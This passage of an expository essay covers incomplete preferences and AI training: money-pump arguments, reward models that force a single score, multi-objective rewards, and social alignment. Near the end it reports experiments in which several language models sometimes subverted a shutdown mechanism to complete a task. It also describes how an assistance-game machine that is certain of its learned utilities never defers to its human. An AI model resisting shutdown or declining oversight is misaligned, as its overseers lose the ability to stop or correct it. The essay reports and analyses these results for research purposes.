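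In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gustafsson objects that when the hospital has B, it has no reason to rule out A. None of its remaining options is better than A, and it should no longer matter that the hospital once had A-plus. Letting a lost opportunity affect the decision looks like the sunk-cost fallacy, as when someone sits through a dull film because they paid for the ticket.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the person in the cinema would rather leave, while the hospital loses nothing by keeping B, since A is not better. The hospital has to decide between two unranked settings, and relying on its past choices is no worse than tossing a coin. But this answers only part of the objection. If the policy is one acceptable way to decide, then accepting A is also acceptable, which leaves the question in step 3 of how two acceptable choices can add up to an irrational series.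 To resist the argument, one must hold either that past choices can make a present one irrational or that a series can be faulty even if no single choice in it is. Philosophers disagree about whether either view is plausible.

Predicting what an agent will do does not require settling that dispute. An agent that follows the policy does not end up with A, whether or not rationality requires it to follow the policy.

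*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns the idea into a general rule for choosing between plans. The rule builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015), which argues that rationality requires neither completeness nor transitivity, only *Suzumura consistency*, which means that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. A ranking with gaps has a completion exactly when it meets this condition. Bradley's choice rule, *Strong Maximality*, first removes every option that is worse than another, and then every option that is exactly as good as one already removed. If preferences are transitive, the second step changes nothing.

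Petersen's version, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, applies this to whole plans and adds a tie-breaker based on the past. At the start, the hospital has three plans: keep A-plus, change to B, or change to B and then to A. The last plan is worse than the first, so the rule removes it and allows either of the others. If the hospital changes to B, A would be acceptable if compared only with B, but the tie-breaker excludes it because the hospital could have kept A-plus.

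Petersen proves that this rule never leads an agent to an outcome worse than another it could have reached, provided the agent knows what will follow from each choice. The result also covers chance events, as long as their probabilities do not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A version in which the agent reasons backwards from its later choices does not need that assumption.

### Whether the gaps survive

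A common objection is that such an agent behaves as if its preferences had no gaps. Once the hospital has exchanged A-plus for B, it will always refuse A, as if it preferred B to A. Each option it turns down can settle more comparisons in this way. One commenter on Petersen's results says the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen calls this concern *trammelling*.

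Petersen answers that an agent can become predictable without having a preference. A mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water may set off towards either. After it takes a few steps towards the hay, an observer can tell where it will end up, but this does not show that it preferred hay to water when it started.

A second test varies the list of options. If the hospital picks B from a list of A, A-plus and B, a complete ranking that puts B above A-plus fits that choice. But the hospital might pick A-plus if it faced the same list again, and a ranking that ties the two would fit both choices. If B-plus is then added to the list, the hospital might still choose A-plus. The tied ranking rules this out because, as in the small-improvement test, it puts B-plus above A-plus. A complete ranking can explain any one course of action after the event, but no single complete ranking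 allows exactly the choices that the hospital's preferences allow.

The objection has more force when options appear that the agent never considered, because a refusal it made without knowing about them can close off later choices. Petersen limits this effect by sorting options into groups, so that the agent can rank any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. However many new choices arise, at least as many options remain open as there are groups. With A-plus added, the hospital's settings form four groups: A-plus and A, B and D, C alone, and E alone. The choice between A-plus, B, C and E would therefore remain open.

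The theorem assumes that options divide into such groups, but often they do not. A new setting that scored 9.5 for helpfulness and 6.5 for caution would be better than both A-plus and B, which are unranked against each other. It would have to share a group with each of them, but A-plus and B cannot be in the same group.

### A committee with vetoes

Bewley's inertia avoids money pumps without memory of past offers. In 2019, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth used this fact to model agents with gaps as committees. Each member, or *subagent*, has a complete ranking and can veto any change. The hospital's representative and officer form such a committee. If they have A-plus and the supplier offers B, the representative vetoes it because B is less helpful, so the supplier cannot start the money pump.

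The committee as a whole has no utility function, since it keeps A if it has A and C if it has C. Wentworth thought financial markets work the same way, because each trader can refuse a bad deal. Subagents therefore seemed able to describe any agent that has gaps in its preferences but avoids exploitation.

The researcher Nate Soares later persuaded Wentworth that this was a mistake. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that the members of a committee gain by agreeing to fill the gaps in their shared preferences. In its example, John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to change the topping. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a change to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a change to pepperoni. If each gives up his veto, they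 can go from mushroom to anchovy and then to pepperoni, so both may gain, because both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

The hospital's settings D, E and B follow the same pattern. Both members prefer B to D, but E is less helpful and more cautious than either. Suppose the hospital starts with D 20% of the time and E 80% of the time. If it has D, the supplier will offer only E, which the representative vetoes. If it has E, the supplier will offer only B, which the officer vetoes.

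If both always gave way, the hospital would often move from E to B, and the average caution score would fall from 6.2 to 6.1, so the officer would refuse the deal. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery in which the representative always gives way and the officer gives way one time in four. This leaves the chance of E unchanged.

| Arrangement | D | E | B | Average helpfulness | Average caution |
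|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| They make the deal | 0% | 80% | 20% | 5.4 | 6.4 |

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a gain of this kind is available whenever one option ranks above another and a third is unranked against both. If a ranking with gaps has no such trio, one can treat its unranked pairs as ties and describe it with a utility function. They conclude that a system whose ranking has gaps has an incentive to change itself until it maximises a single utility function.

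They present this as an intuitive argument and list several weaknesses. The members ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make the deal. They must also agree about how likely each offer is. An officer who expected to start with E more often than the representative did might reject the same terms. If an option is valuable mainly because someone may later exchange it for something better, its value changes over time, so the members need a policy that can change too.

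### How much of a ranking an agent needs

In the discussion of the results on planning, Petersen replies that Wentworth and Lorell's committee loses because it looks only one step ahead and keeps what it has unless the next option is better. An agent that compared whole policies would see that using both vetoes gives lower averages than the deal, and could reject that policy without first ranking E against B or D.

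But within a single problem, an agent that always avoids such losses behaves as if it had an exact weight. This is because, as in the case against E, every policy that no other policy beats on the averages is optimal at some weight if the agent can randomise. Refusing to replace D with E makes sense only if the weight on helpfulness is at least 0.6, and refusing to replace E with B makes sense only if it is at most 0.2, so no weight justifies both refusals. The deal is optimal at a weight of exactly 0.2.

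The agent need not have had this weight in advance, and it could act on a different one in the next problem. The further ahead it plans, the less freedom it has to change weights. If it treats two problems as one and cares about its total score on each criterion, acting on a weight of 0.1 in the first and 0.7 in the second can leave it worse off on both criteria than it could have been. An agent that planned its whole life as one problem would have to act on the same weight throughout, although its preferences would not determine which weight.

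The exchange therefore does not show that an agent must have a complete ranking to avoid a sure loss. Discussions of AI safety have often cited "coherence theorems" as proof that it must, and Thornley checked what the theorems prove. Under Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, an agent maximises expected utility if and only if it satisfies their axioms, but the theorem does not cover what happens to agents that violate them. Dutch book arguments, which show that some sets of bets guarantee a loss, concern probabilities and place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem does concern losses, but it assumes completeness. Money-pump arguments do conclude that agents without complete rankings are open to a sure loss, but they need premises that one can reasonably reject.

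Rationality might still require complete preferences if steps 4 and 6 of Gustafsson's argument are correct. Wentworth and Lorell also give a good reason to expect that agents that use vetoes and can make binding deals will lose the gaps in their preferences.

How an advanced AI system chooses when no option is best may matter less than the debate suggests. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, recommends using several kinds of model for such systems, and suggests that asking what goals a system will have is sometimes more useful than asking how it makes decisions. Knowing that a system ranks every outcome reveals little about its goals. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) points out that a utility function can cover an agent's actions as well as its final resources. An agent could therefore rank every possible outcome and still prefer earning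 less honestly to earning more by fraud.

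## How AI training turns disagreement into a single score

An agent can keep the gaps in its ranking only if its training preserves them. Language model training usually removes them early, when developers ask people to choose between two outputs and then convert the choices into a single number for each output.

### From comparisons to a reward

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. It has four steps:

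1. A language model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person, the *annotator*, picks the better one.
2. The developers assume that each reply y has a hidden score, r(y), its *reward*. Under the *Bradley-Terry model*, the chance that an annotator prefers y to z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal rewards give a chance of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.
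3. They train a second model, the *reward model*, to produce the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.
4. They train the language model to write replies with high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. If this training works perfectly, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where β sets how hard the training pushes.

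The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists Bradley-Terry as the basis of the most common way to train reward models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that Bradley-Terry is popular because it leads to a simple formula, and does not capture every reason people's answers vary, such as fatigue or disagreement about values.

This process imposes completeness in two places. Annotators have to name a winner, so the data contain no unranked pairs. Even if they could decline to choose, the reward model would still give each response a single number. Any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, so the model can represent a preference or a tie, but it can't represent two responses as incomparable.

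### Three facts that no score fits

The hospital's assistant could write three replies to a patient's question, one each under settings A, A-plus and B. Half the annotators care most about helpfulness and prefer both A and A-plus to B. The other half care most about caution and prefer B to both. Everyone prefers A-plus to A because it is slightly better on both criteria.

In the Bradley-Terry model, an even split between two options means they have equal rewards. If B splits evenly with both A and A-plus, as in the small-improvement test, then A and A-plus must also have equal rewards. The model would therefore predict an even split between A and A-plus, even though everyone prefers A-plus.

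Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition for a score to fit the comparison data. Each reply y must have a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y beating z are h(y) to h(z). The odds then multiply along a chain, so even odds for A-plus against B and for B against A require even odds for A-plus against A. When the data break this condition, training produces the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that annotators compared more often.

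If annotators compare each of the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 0.76 for A-plus, 0 for B and −0.76 for A.

| Comparison | Annotators who agree | Prediction from the rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A-plus over A | 100% | 82% |
| A-plus over B | 50% | 68% |
| B over A | 50% | 68% |

The reward model places B exactly halfway between A and A-plus, although the annotators were evenly divided when they compared B with each of them. This would happen even if A-plus were better than A by only a hundredth of a point, as long as every annotator noticed the difference.

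The last step of training can then turn a small error into a large one. If the original language model was equally likely to write each reply and β is 5, the trained model is 44 times as likely to write A-plus as B.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) sets a weaker requirement, that a reply must have a higher reward than another if a majority prefers it. Rewards can meet this requirement unless the majority preferences form a cycle. The three replies have no such cycle, since the only majority preference is for A-plus over A. But any scores that place A-plus above A meet the requirement, wherever they place B, so it gives no support to where B ends up.

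### What happens to "I can't choose"

Annotators who cannot rank A against B and toss a coin produce the same even split as two opposing camps of equal size. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person is not enough to distinguish general indifference from a population divided between strong opposing preferences. Two comparisons per person can be enough, under certain assumptions about how people's preferences vary. For example, an annotator from either camp would answer the same way whether B was compared with A or A-plus, while someone tossing coins would switch sides half the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a similar result, in which rankings of at least three replies are needed to identify the different types of annotator.

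A more direct solution is to let people say they can't choose. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that datasets of human preferences rarely include an "indifferent" option, because the answer seems to carry no useful information. Developers who do record ties often remove them before training. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used a fixed rule to compare answers to legal questions on up to four criteria, such as faithfulness and completeness. Of 3,600 comparisons, it kept the 1,220 with a winner and discarded the rest as ties. Reiichiro Nakano and colleagues instead count a tie as half a preference in each direction, according to *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025).

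| How developers treat "I can't choose" | Effect on A, A-plus and B |
|---|---|
| Make the annotator pick one | B lands between A and A-plus if the picks split evenly |
| Count half a preference each way | The same |
| Discard the answer | A-plus beats A, and other data determine B's reward |

Offering the extra answer therefore achieves little if the developers still fit a single score. Its main benefit would be a record of which comparisons people found impossible, and all three treatments lose that record.

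When undecided annotators are forced to choose, their choices may not split evenly between the options. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when language models could no longer answer "uncertain", almost all of their "uncertain" answers became "yes". People may behave differently, but developers also use language models as annotators. If an annotating model always chose A when it could not decide, the reward model would learn a firm preference for A that came only from the lack of an "uncertain" option.

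### A rational person who looks erratic

Forced choices can also affect whether a machine leaves decisions to people. Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon study this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, using a model called the *assistance game*. In this game, a machine tries to maximise a person's utility, which it must learn from her choices. It can carry out a proposal, do nothing, or defer to her. If it defers, she either lets the proposal go ahead or switches the machine off, which leaves things as they were.

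If the human always picks what is better for her, deferring to her is never worse than the machine's other two moves. If she sometimes makes mistakes, a machine that knows her utilities for certain does better by acting on its own. For example, if the proposal is worth 7 to her, the status quo is worth 6, and she picks wrongly one time in ten, acting alone gives her 7, while deferring gives her 6.9 on average.

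Uncertainty can reverse this. If the proposal is equally likely to be worth 9 or 5, acting alone still gives her 7 on average. Deferring to her gives her 7.3, because she usually stops the proposal when it is worth only 5.

Benavoli and colleagues then consider a fully rational person who has two utility functions, such as helpfulness and caution, and no fixed way of trading one against the other:

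1. Whenever she has to choose between x and y, she puts a weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on caution, and picks the option with the higher total. The weight varies from one choice to the next, with an average of t and a small standard deviation of τ.
2. Let h be x's lead over y in helpfulness and c its lead in caution, either of which may be negative. She picks x when wh + (1 − w)c is above zero.
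3. If w is roughly normally distributed, so is this total. Its average is th + (1 − t)c and its standard deviation is τ|h − c|.
4. She therefore picks x with a probability of about Φ([th + (1 − t)c] / [τ|h − c|]), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.
5. A person with only one utility function who made random errors would follow a formula of the same form. The one difference is that here the size of the errors depends on the pair.

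With t = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, she picks A over B about 16% of the time. She always picks B over D, because D does not score higher than B under any weight. A machine that assumes complete preferences would conclude that she prefers B to A and would wrongly treat her choices of A as mistakes. If the machine is also certain of the averaged utility it has learned, it will never defer to her.

If the person is allowed to leave pairs unranked, the machine can learn both utilities and compare its possible moves by dominance. No other move then dominates deferring to her, as long as she is rational.

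The result assumes that the machine has no aim except her utility and knows how her choices vary. The machine refuses to defer in every case only if it is certain of what it has learned. If it is uncertain, it may still defer, but it has less reason to than if it had recognised her as rational. Under dominance, deferring is permissible but not required, and if the proposal and the status quo are unranked, nothing dominates acting alone either.

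Benavoli and colleagues call the current way of collecting preferences "flawed from the start". Their results are at least as strong a criticism of reward models that give a single estimate with no measure of uncertainty. In 1,000 simulations with ordinary noisy preferences, a machine using such a model never deferred.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

When annotators disagree, fitting a single reward model also determines how much each side's view counts. With unlimited data and a reward model that can give each reply any number, the rewards rank replies by their *Borda scores*. A reply's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. At the best fit, the Borda score predicted from the rewards equals the actual one for every reply. A higher reward means a higher predicted score, so a reply with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward.

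Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues restated the Borda result for training from human feedback in a 2024 paper.

Suppose that 60% of annotators rank the hospital's settings by helpfulness and 40% by caution, and that they compare every pair equally often. The table shows each setting's Borda score for three lists of options.

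| Setting | A, B and C | A, B, C and D | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 50% | 67% | 65% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| D | – | 33% | 40% |
| E | – | – | 45% |

With all five settings in the data, B gets the highest reward because few annotators rank it low, even though 60% of annotators think A is best. With only A, B and C, A comes first. Adding D puts B ahead, although no annotator has changed their mind about A and B.

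The Borda count's violation of independence matters for language models because they produce many near-copies of the same answer. A reply can score higher just because the data contain several slightly worse versions of it. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others, though someone must still decide what counts as close.

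Some developers replace the annotators' answers on each pair with the majority's answer before they fit the rewards. This leads to the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. The hospital's ranking would be A, B, D, E, C, as the 60% want, and the other 40% would have no influence.

Both rules respect unanimous preferences if the reward model can give each reply any score. But real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, and a single set of parameters has to fit every comparison. Luise Ge and colleagues proved that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the best overall fit can reverse a preference that everyone shares. So the reward model could in principle rank D above B, even though everyone at the hospital prefers B and this is the only comparison on which they all agree.

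### Averaging weights for heart transplants

A single score can also come from weights that people can inspect. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues asked 26 people from academic communities to compare possible results of the US system for allocating donor hearts. Each result covered six objectives, and about 40 answers per person were enough to estimate that person's weights. They averaged the weights and trained a policy to maximise the resulting score. They then compared this policy, in a simulation of April to December 2019, with the current policy and with a "greedy" one that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life.

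| Objective | Average weight | Current policy | Greedy policy | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged patients | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
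| Miles per donor heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |

The optimised policy is better than the current one on everything except distance. Anyone who gives life years at least two fifths as much weight as distance would prefer it, so this choice hardly requires averaging respondents' weights. The choice between the optimised and greedy policies is harder because the greedy policy gains slightly more life years but the optimised one does more for disadvantaged patients. With the average weights, the optimised policy scores 0.441 and the greedy policy 0.430, but a respondent who cared only about life years would prefer the greedy policy.

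Before averaging, the researchers had to put everyone's weights on a common scale. Their method makes the squares of each person's weights add up to 1, and they mention that one could instead make the weights themselves add up to 1. Neither choice changes how any one person ranks the options, but it can change the group's decision. Suppose the hospital's patients' representative cares only about helpfulness, while the safety officer gives helpfulness a quarter of the weight and caution three quarters:

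- If each person's weights add up to 1, the average weight on helpfulness is 0.625, and A has the highest total.
- If the squares add up to 1, the officer's weights become 0.32 and 0.95. Helpfulness then gets 58% of the combined weight, and B has the highest total.

Using squares gives more influence to people who care about several objectives. With six objectives, someone who weights them all equally counts almost two and a half times as much as someone who cares about only one.

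The starting point of each scale also affects the reported percentages. Zilberstein and colleagues report that the current policy achieves 66% of the score that perfect foresight would allow, and the optimised policy achieves 95%. Their scale for waiting-list survival starts at 50%. Starting it at zero, with the same exchange rates, would add 0.28 to every score and raise the current policy's percentage to 79%. The policies' ranking would not change, so it is more informative than the percentages.

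The respondents could also answer "too close to call", which they did for 12 of the 260 questions that tested the estimated weights. When the algorithm estimates the weights, it treats this answer as meaning that the two results are almost equally good. If someone gave it because they could not compare A and B, the algorithm would estimate their weight on helpfulness at about 0.6, even though they had no exchange rate between the objectives.

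### Whether one score is the right target

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI developers should not aim at complete preferences. A single reward assumes that people can always weigh their values against each other. One counterexample is a person choosing between staying in a democracy, where they are at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments that found gaps in people's preferences. A utility function is therefore an approximation at best, and it does not record why someone made a trade-off.

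They suggest modelling human decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options by each value separately, then weigh the values against each other where they can, and finally choose, even if some pairs remain unranked. Rewards with several components are one way to build such a model. They accept learned rewards for narrow tasks where people are willing to make the trade-offs. For general assistants, they would replace preferences as the target with standards that suit the system's role and that the people affected have agreed on. For example, the hospital's staff and patients would discuss what a good assistant does when someone reports chest pain, instead of voting on pairs of replies.

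Such standards would explain the assistant's behaviour better than a reward does. But people who disagree about A and B may also disagree about the standards, or about what to do when two standards conflict. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about the written "constitutions" that some developers use, which are themselves made by combining people's preferences over principles.

A single score is practical because training needs something compact to optimise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that a list of comparisons would take up a lot of space and give little guidance in new situations.

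Developers can avoid the single score by training directly on a model of pairwise preferences. One such method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, looks for a mix of replies that no other mix beats on average. In the example with three replies, it rules out A and allows any mix of the two maximal options, A-plus and B. But for the 60–40 split over the hospital's five settings, it chooses A every time, so it does not protect a minority.

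Models of pairwise preferences also need more data. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares them with reward models in a simple case where a score does fit the preferences. If annotators give ten answers on each pair of five settings, a reward model can use 40 answers to place each setting, while a pairwise model learns each pair from only ten. The pairwise model may then make larger errors, which training can exploit. Reward models have this advantage where annotators mostly agree, but it depends on a score fitting the data, and the example of A, A-plus and B shows how easily that can fail.

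Another argument for a single score is that the assistant has to reply in some way. If A and B have equal rewards and the original model wrote replies like A nine times as often as replies like B, the trained model will do so too. Its choice would then depend on the original model's habits, which nobody approved. People can at least object to an explicit exchange rate. This is a good argument for publishing weights, as the heart-transplant researchers did, but a weaker one for a reward model trained on comparisons, because nobody chose its exchange rates or wrote them down.

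## AI systems that keep their objectives separate

If nobody has agreed on how to weigh helpfulness against caution, a developer can score an AI system on each separately and decide the trade-off later. Researchers call this *multi-objective reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize its total of a single reward. In the multi-objective version, each action produces a list of rewards, one per objective, so the total over time is also a list.

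The aim is to find the undominated *policies*, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. If the hospital's five settings were the only policies, the undominated ones would be A, B, C and E. Somebody still has to pick one. If the developer fixes the weights before training, the result is a single score again, although people can inspect the weights. If the developer trains many policies and lets the hospital pick afterwards, training takes more computation, but the hospital can see what each policy does before choosing. A system can also take the weights as an input, so that each user chooses them.

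The separate rewards can come from people's comparisons. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns them in this way and proves that they can guide the training of undominated policies. Some methods ask people to judge one objective at a time or to compare behaviours under stated weights. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, ask for less. People see two behaviours, x and y, and choose one of four labels, including "incomparable". Each label has a score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score:

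- *x is better*: half the sum of x's leads over y on the d objectives.
- *y is better*: the same number with the opposite sign.
- *Equally good*: a constant, α.
- *Incomparable*: β + γ√d × s, where s is the standard deviation of the leads, and β and γ are constants.

The leads vary most when the objectives conflict. In the hospital's scores, A leads B by 2 on helpfulness but trails by 3 on caution, so with α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of about 90%. The probability is also about 90% when B is compared with A-plus, the slightly improved version of A. The model can therefore leave B unranked against both A and A-plus, which no single score can do. For B against D, where both leads are 1, "B is better" is the most likely label, at 47%.

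This flexibility makes training harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, the fitting problem is not convex for any model that predicts sensible labels in the extreme cases, so training may stop at an inferior fit. The developer must also specify the number of objectives, and finding the smallest number that would explain a given partial ordering is NP-hard.

### What rewards cannot express

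Adding up rewards over time creates another limit. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine that Alice has a task for Bob, a learning agent she can guide only through rewards. The rewards are *Markov*, meaning they depend on the current situation and action but not on anything earlier. Alice's task may be a partial ordering of Bob's policies, and Abel and colleagues prove that some of these orderings cannot be expressed by any Markov reward.

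The following case has the same structure as one of their examples. An assistant receives two messages in turn and either answers each one or refers it to a nurse. The hospital considers it equally good to refer only the first message, only the second, or both, and considers it worse to answer both.

1. Referring both ties with referring only the first, so the second message must earn the same reward whether the assistant answers or refers it.
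2. Referring both also ties with referring only the second, so the same is true of the first message.
3. Answering both therefore earns as much as the other policies, although the hospital ranks it lower.

The ties cause the problem. If the hospital drops them, a reward of 1 for each referral ranks every acceptable policy above answering both. Leaving some pairs unranked makes the task easier, because a reward fits a partial ordering as long as it agrees with the comparisons the ordering contains, and it can rank the remaining pairs in any way.

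However, even two comparisons can be impossible to satisfy with rewards that ignore earlier actions. Suppose the hospital wants the assistant to treat the two messages consistently, so it ranks referring both above referring only the first, and answering both above referring only the second. It leaves the other four pairs unranked. The first comparison requires a higher reward for referring the second message than for answering it, and the second comparison requires the opposite. Giving each objective its own reward does not help, because neither action can dominate the other in one comparison and be dominated by it in the other. The reward would have to depend on what happened to the first message. Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the whole history are a reasonable target for learning, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly.

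They also give efficient algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward or show that none exists. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) revisits another of their examples, in which two policies differ only in a situation that neither reaches, so no reward can rank one above the other. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact condition under which some reward makes a given set of policies optimal and all others worse. Each situation must have a list of permitted actions, and the set must contain every policy that follows these lists. "Always go in the same direction" does not meet this condition. Neither does playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, because a policy that always played rock would earn just as much. For the same reason, a Markov reward cannot make an even lottery between B and C the only optimal policy.

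### Weights that a user can set

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists MO-ODPO and SIPO, both from 2025, among the methods that train language models on several objectives jointly and often let people adjust the trade-off. People may do this by setting a *preference vector*, which is a list of weights for the objectives. In a simple design, the model receives the weights with the user's prompt, and training favours replies with a high weighted total score.

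The hospital's scores illustrate how much such a control can change a model's replies. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write a reply in the style of each setting. Training then multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(5 × its weighted score), as in the formula for ordinary reward training.

| Weight on helpfulness | Ranking | Most likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | C, B, E, D, A | C, 12 times as likely as B |
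| 0.42 | B, C, E, A, D | B, 1.6 times as likely as C |
| 0.70 | A, B, D, E, C | A, 12 times as likely as B |

Each weight gives a complete ranking, so no pair of options is left unranked once a user sets the control. The design makes the trade-off visible and lets each user choose a weight, but it gives them no reason to prefer one weight over another. Users who never change the control get the developer's default.

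The hospital could limit the control to weights between 0.30 and 0.45. Only B and C could then come first, and patients would choose between them. This arrangement seems reasonable when a patient's setting affects only that patient, but it works less well if the setting also determines how many messages the nurses must answer.

Stakeholders who set a single weight together may have reason to exaggerate. Suppose the patients' representative wants a weight of 0.5, the safety officer wants 0.3, and the hospital takes the average, 0.4, at which B and C tie. If the representative claims to want 0.6, the average rises to 0.45 and B wins. Cai and colleagues describe research that treats training as a game between the people who supply the preferences and looks for weighting rules that encourage them to report truthfully.

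### Strict priority

A developer can avoid exchange rates by putting the objectives in order of importance. Under *strict priority*, also called *lexicographic* priority, the first objective ranks any two options that score differently on it, and the second only breaks ties. If caution comes first, the hospital's ranking is C, E, B, D, A. Helpfulness has no influence here because no two settings have the same caution score. Measuring caution more finely leaves fewer ties for helpfulness to break.

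*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* recommends giving obedience strict priority in the *shutdown problem*. The problem is to design a system that shuts down when told to, neither prevents nor causes the instruction, and otherwise does useful work. If disobeying carries only a finite penalty, a valuable enough task can outweigh it. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues therefore make obedience count infinitely more than the task. They suggest that an operator's instructions in a system prompt could take priority over a user's requests in the same way.

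Writing an instruction in the system prompt does not by itself create this priority. Benavoli and colleagues cite experiments by Schlatter and others in which several language models sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's prompt.

Strict priority suits a shutdown instruction because most actions do not conflict with it, so a system can choose among them using its second objective. It is much less suitable for an aim such as "minimise the risk to patients". An assistant that put this aim first would refer a message to a nurse to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, however much the patient needed a quick answer.

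One compromise is to give strict priority only to a minimum level of caution and choose the most helpful setting that meets it. A minimum of 3 selects A, 6 selects B, 6.5 selects E (as before) and 8 selects C. The hospital no longer needs an exchange rate, but any setting except D can win, depending on the minimum chosen.

### Following what people agree on

A system could also act on the comparisons people agree on without settling the ones they don't. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish *direct alignment*, with the goals of whoever operates an AI system, from *social alignment*, with the goals of everyone it affects. Because voting paradoxes and Arrow's theorem are obstacles to a complete social ranking, they call a system socially aligned if its choices respect the partial ordering that society shares. If people agree that x is better than y and z, but not on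 how y and z compare, the system should choose x, or either of the others if x is unavailable.

Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, but they think humanity as a whole still shares some important judgements. Two examples are that AI should not cause human extinction and that people should take part in the most momentous decisions made by autonomous weapons. A partial ordering can include such limits without settling every other dispute.

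Outside those limits, the operator is often free to decide. Korinek and Balwit consider this appropriate where people agree that operators should have that freedom, for example in designing products or competing with other firms. They want political institutions to settle matters on which people are in conflict. The ordering leaves the pair unranked in both cases, so people must decide separately who may choose.

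An example from Korinek and Balwit shows how leaving options unranked may benefit someone who profits from harm. Mark runs a recommendation system that keeps people on a social network. He learns that it increases political polarisation but does not change the system. Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of social alignment. But if the ordering required unanimity, Mark's preference for continuing would be enough to leave "continue" and "stop" unranked, and his system would count as aligned.

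Korinek and Balwit would also accept near-universal agreement, which removes Mark's veto if he is the only one who objects. It may not remove the veto of an industry with many employees and satisfied customers. As with ELECTRE's concordance threshold, any requirement weaker than unanimity can bring back cycles if there are enough options.

Delay can favour operators too. Korinek and Balwit observe that mass surveillance once needed so much labour that laws against it would have been redundant. AI has made surveillance cheap, so new limits are necessary, and until people agree on them, anyone who wants to watch others benefits. Banning every contested use until there is agreement would shift the advantage to opponents, but it would also let a few of them block systems that help many people. Korinek and Balwit suggest impact assessments for AI, like those for roads and airports. These could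 reveal harms sooner, though they would not determine which side should be disadvantaged by the delay.

### Sending hard choices to people

Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, a workshop draft, would instead have the system stop and ask. A conventional system can recommend one option, recommend the other or toss a coin. Chang adds a fourth output, which marks the choice as hard because the options are on a par. In the draft's main example, a firm uses the system to hire:

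1. The system finds that Arun is more productive and Bing is a more creative colleague, and that neither is better overall. It flags the choice.
2. The hiring committee discusses the two candidates and may commit the firm to productivity.
3. The system makes productivity just important enough to put Arun ahead, while keeping the rankings it has already given.
4. It applies the new weight to later candidates.

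If the committee picks Arun without such a commitment, the system records the choice but still treats similar cases as hard. Chang insists that people must actually make the commitment, and that correctly predicting it is not enough. If the committee only pretended to value productivity more, the system would later rank Charlie above the slightly less productive Delicia, even though that choice is hard by the committee's real values.

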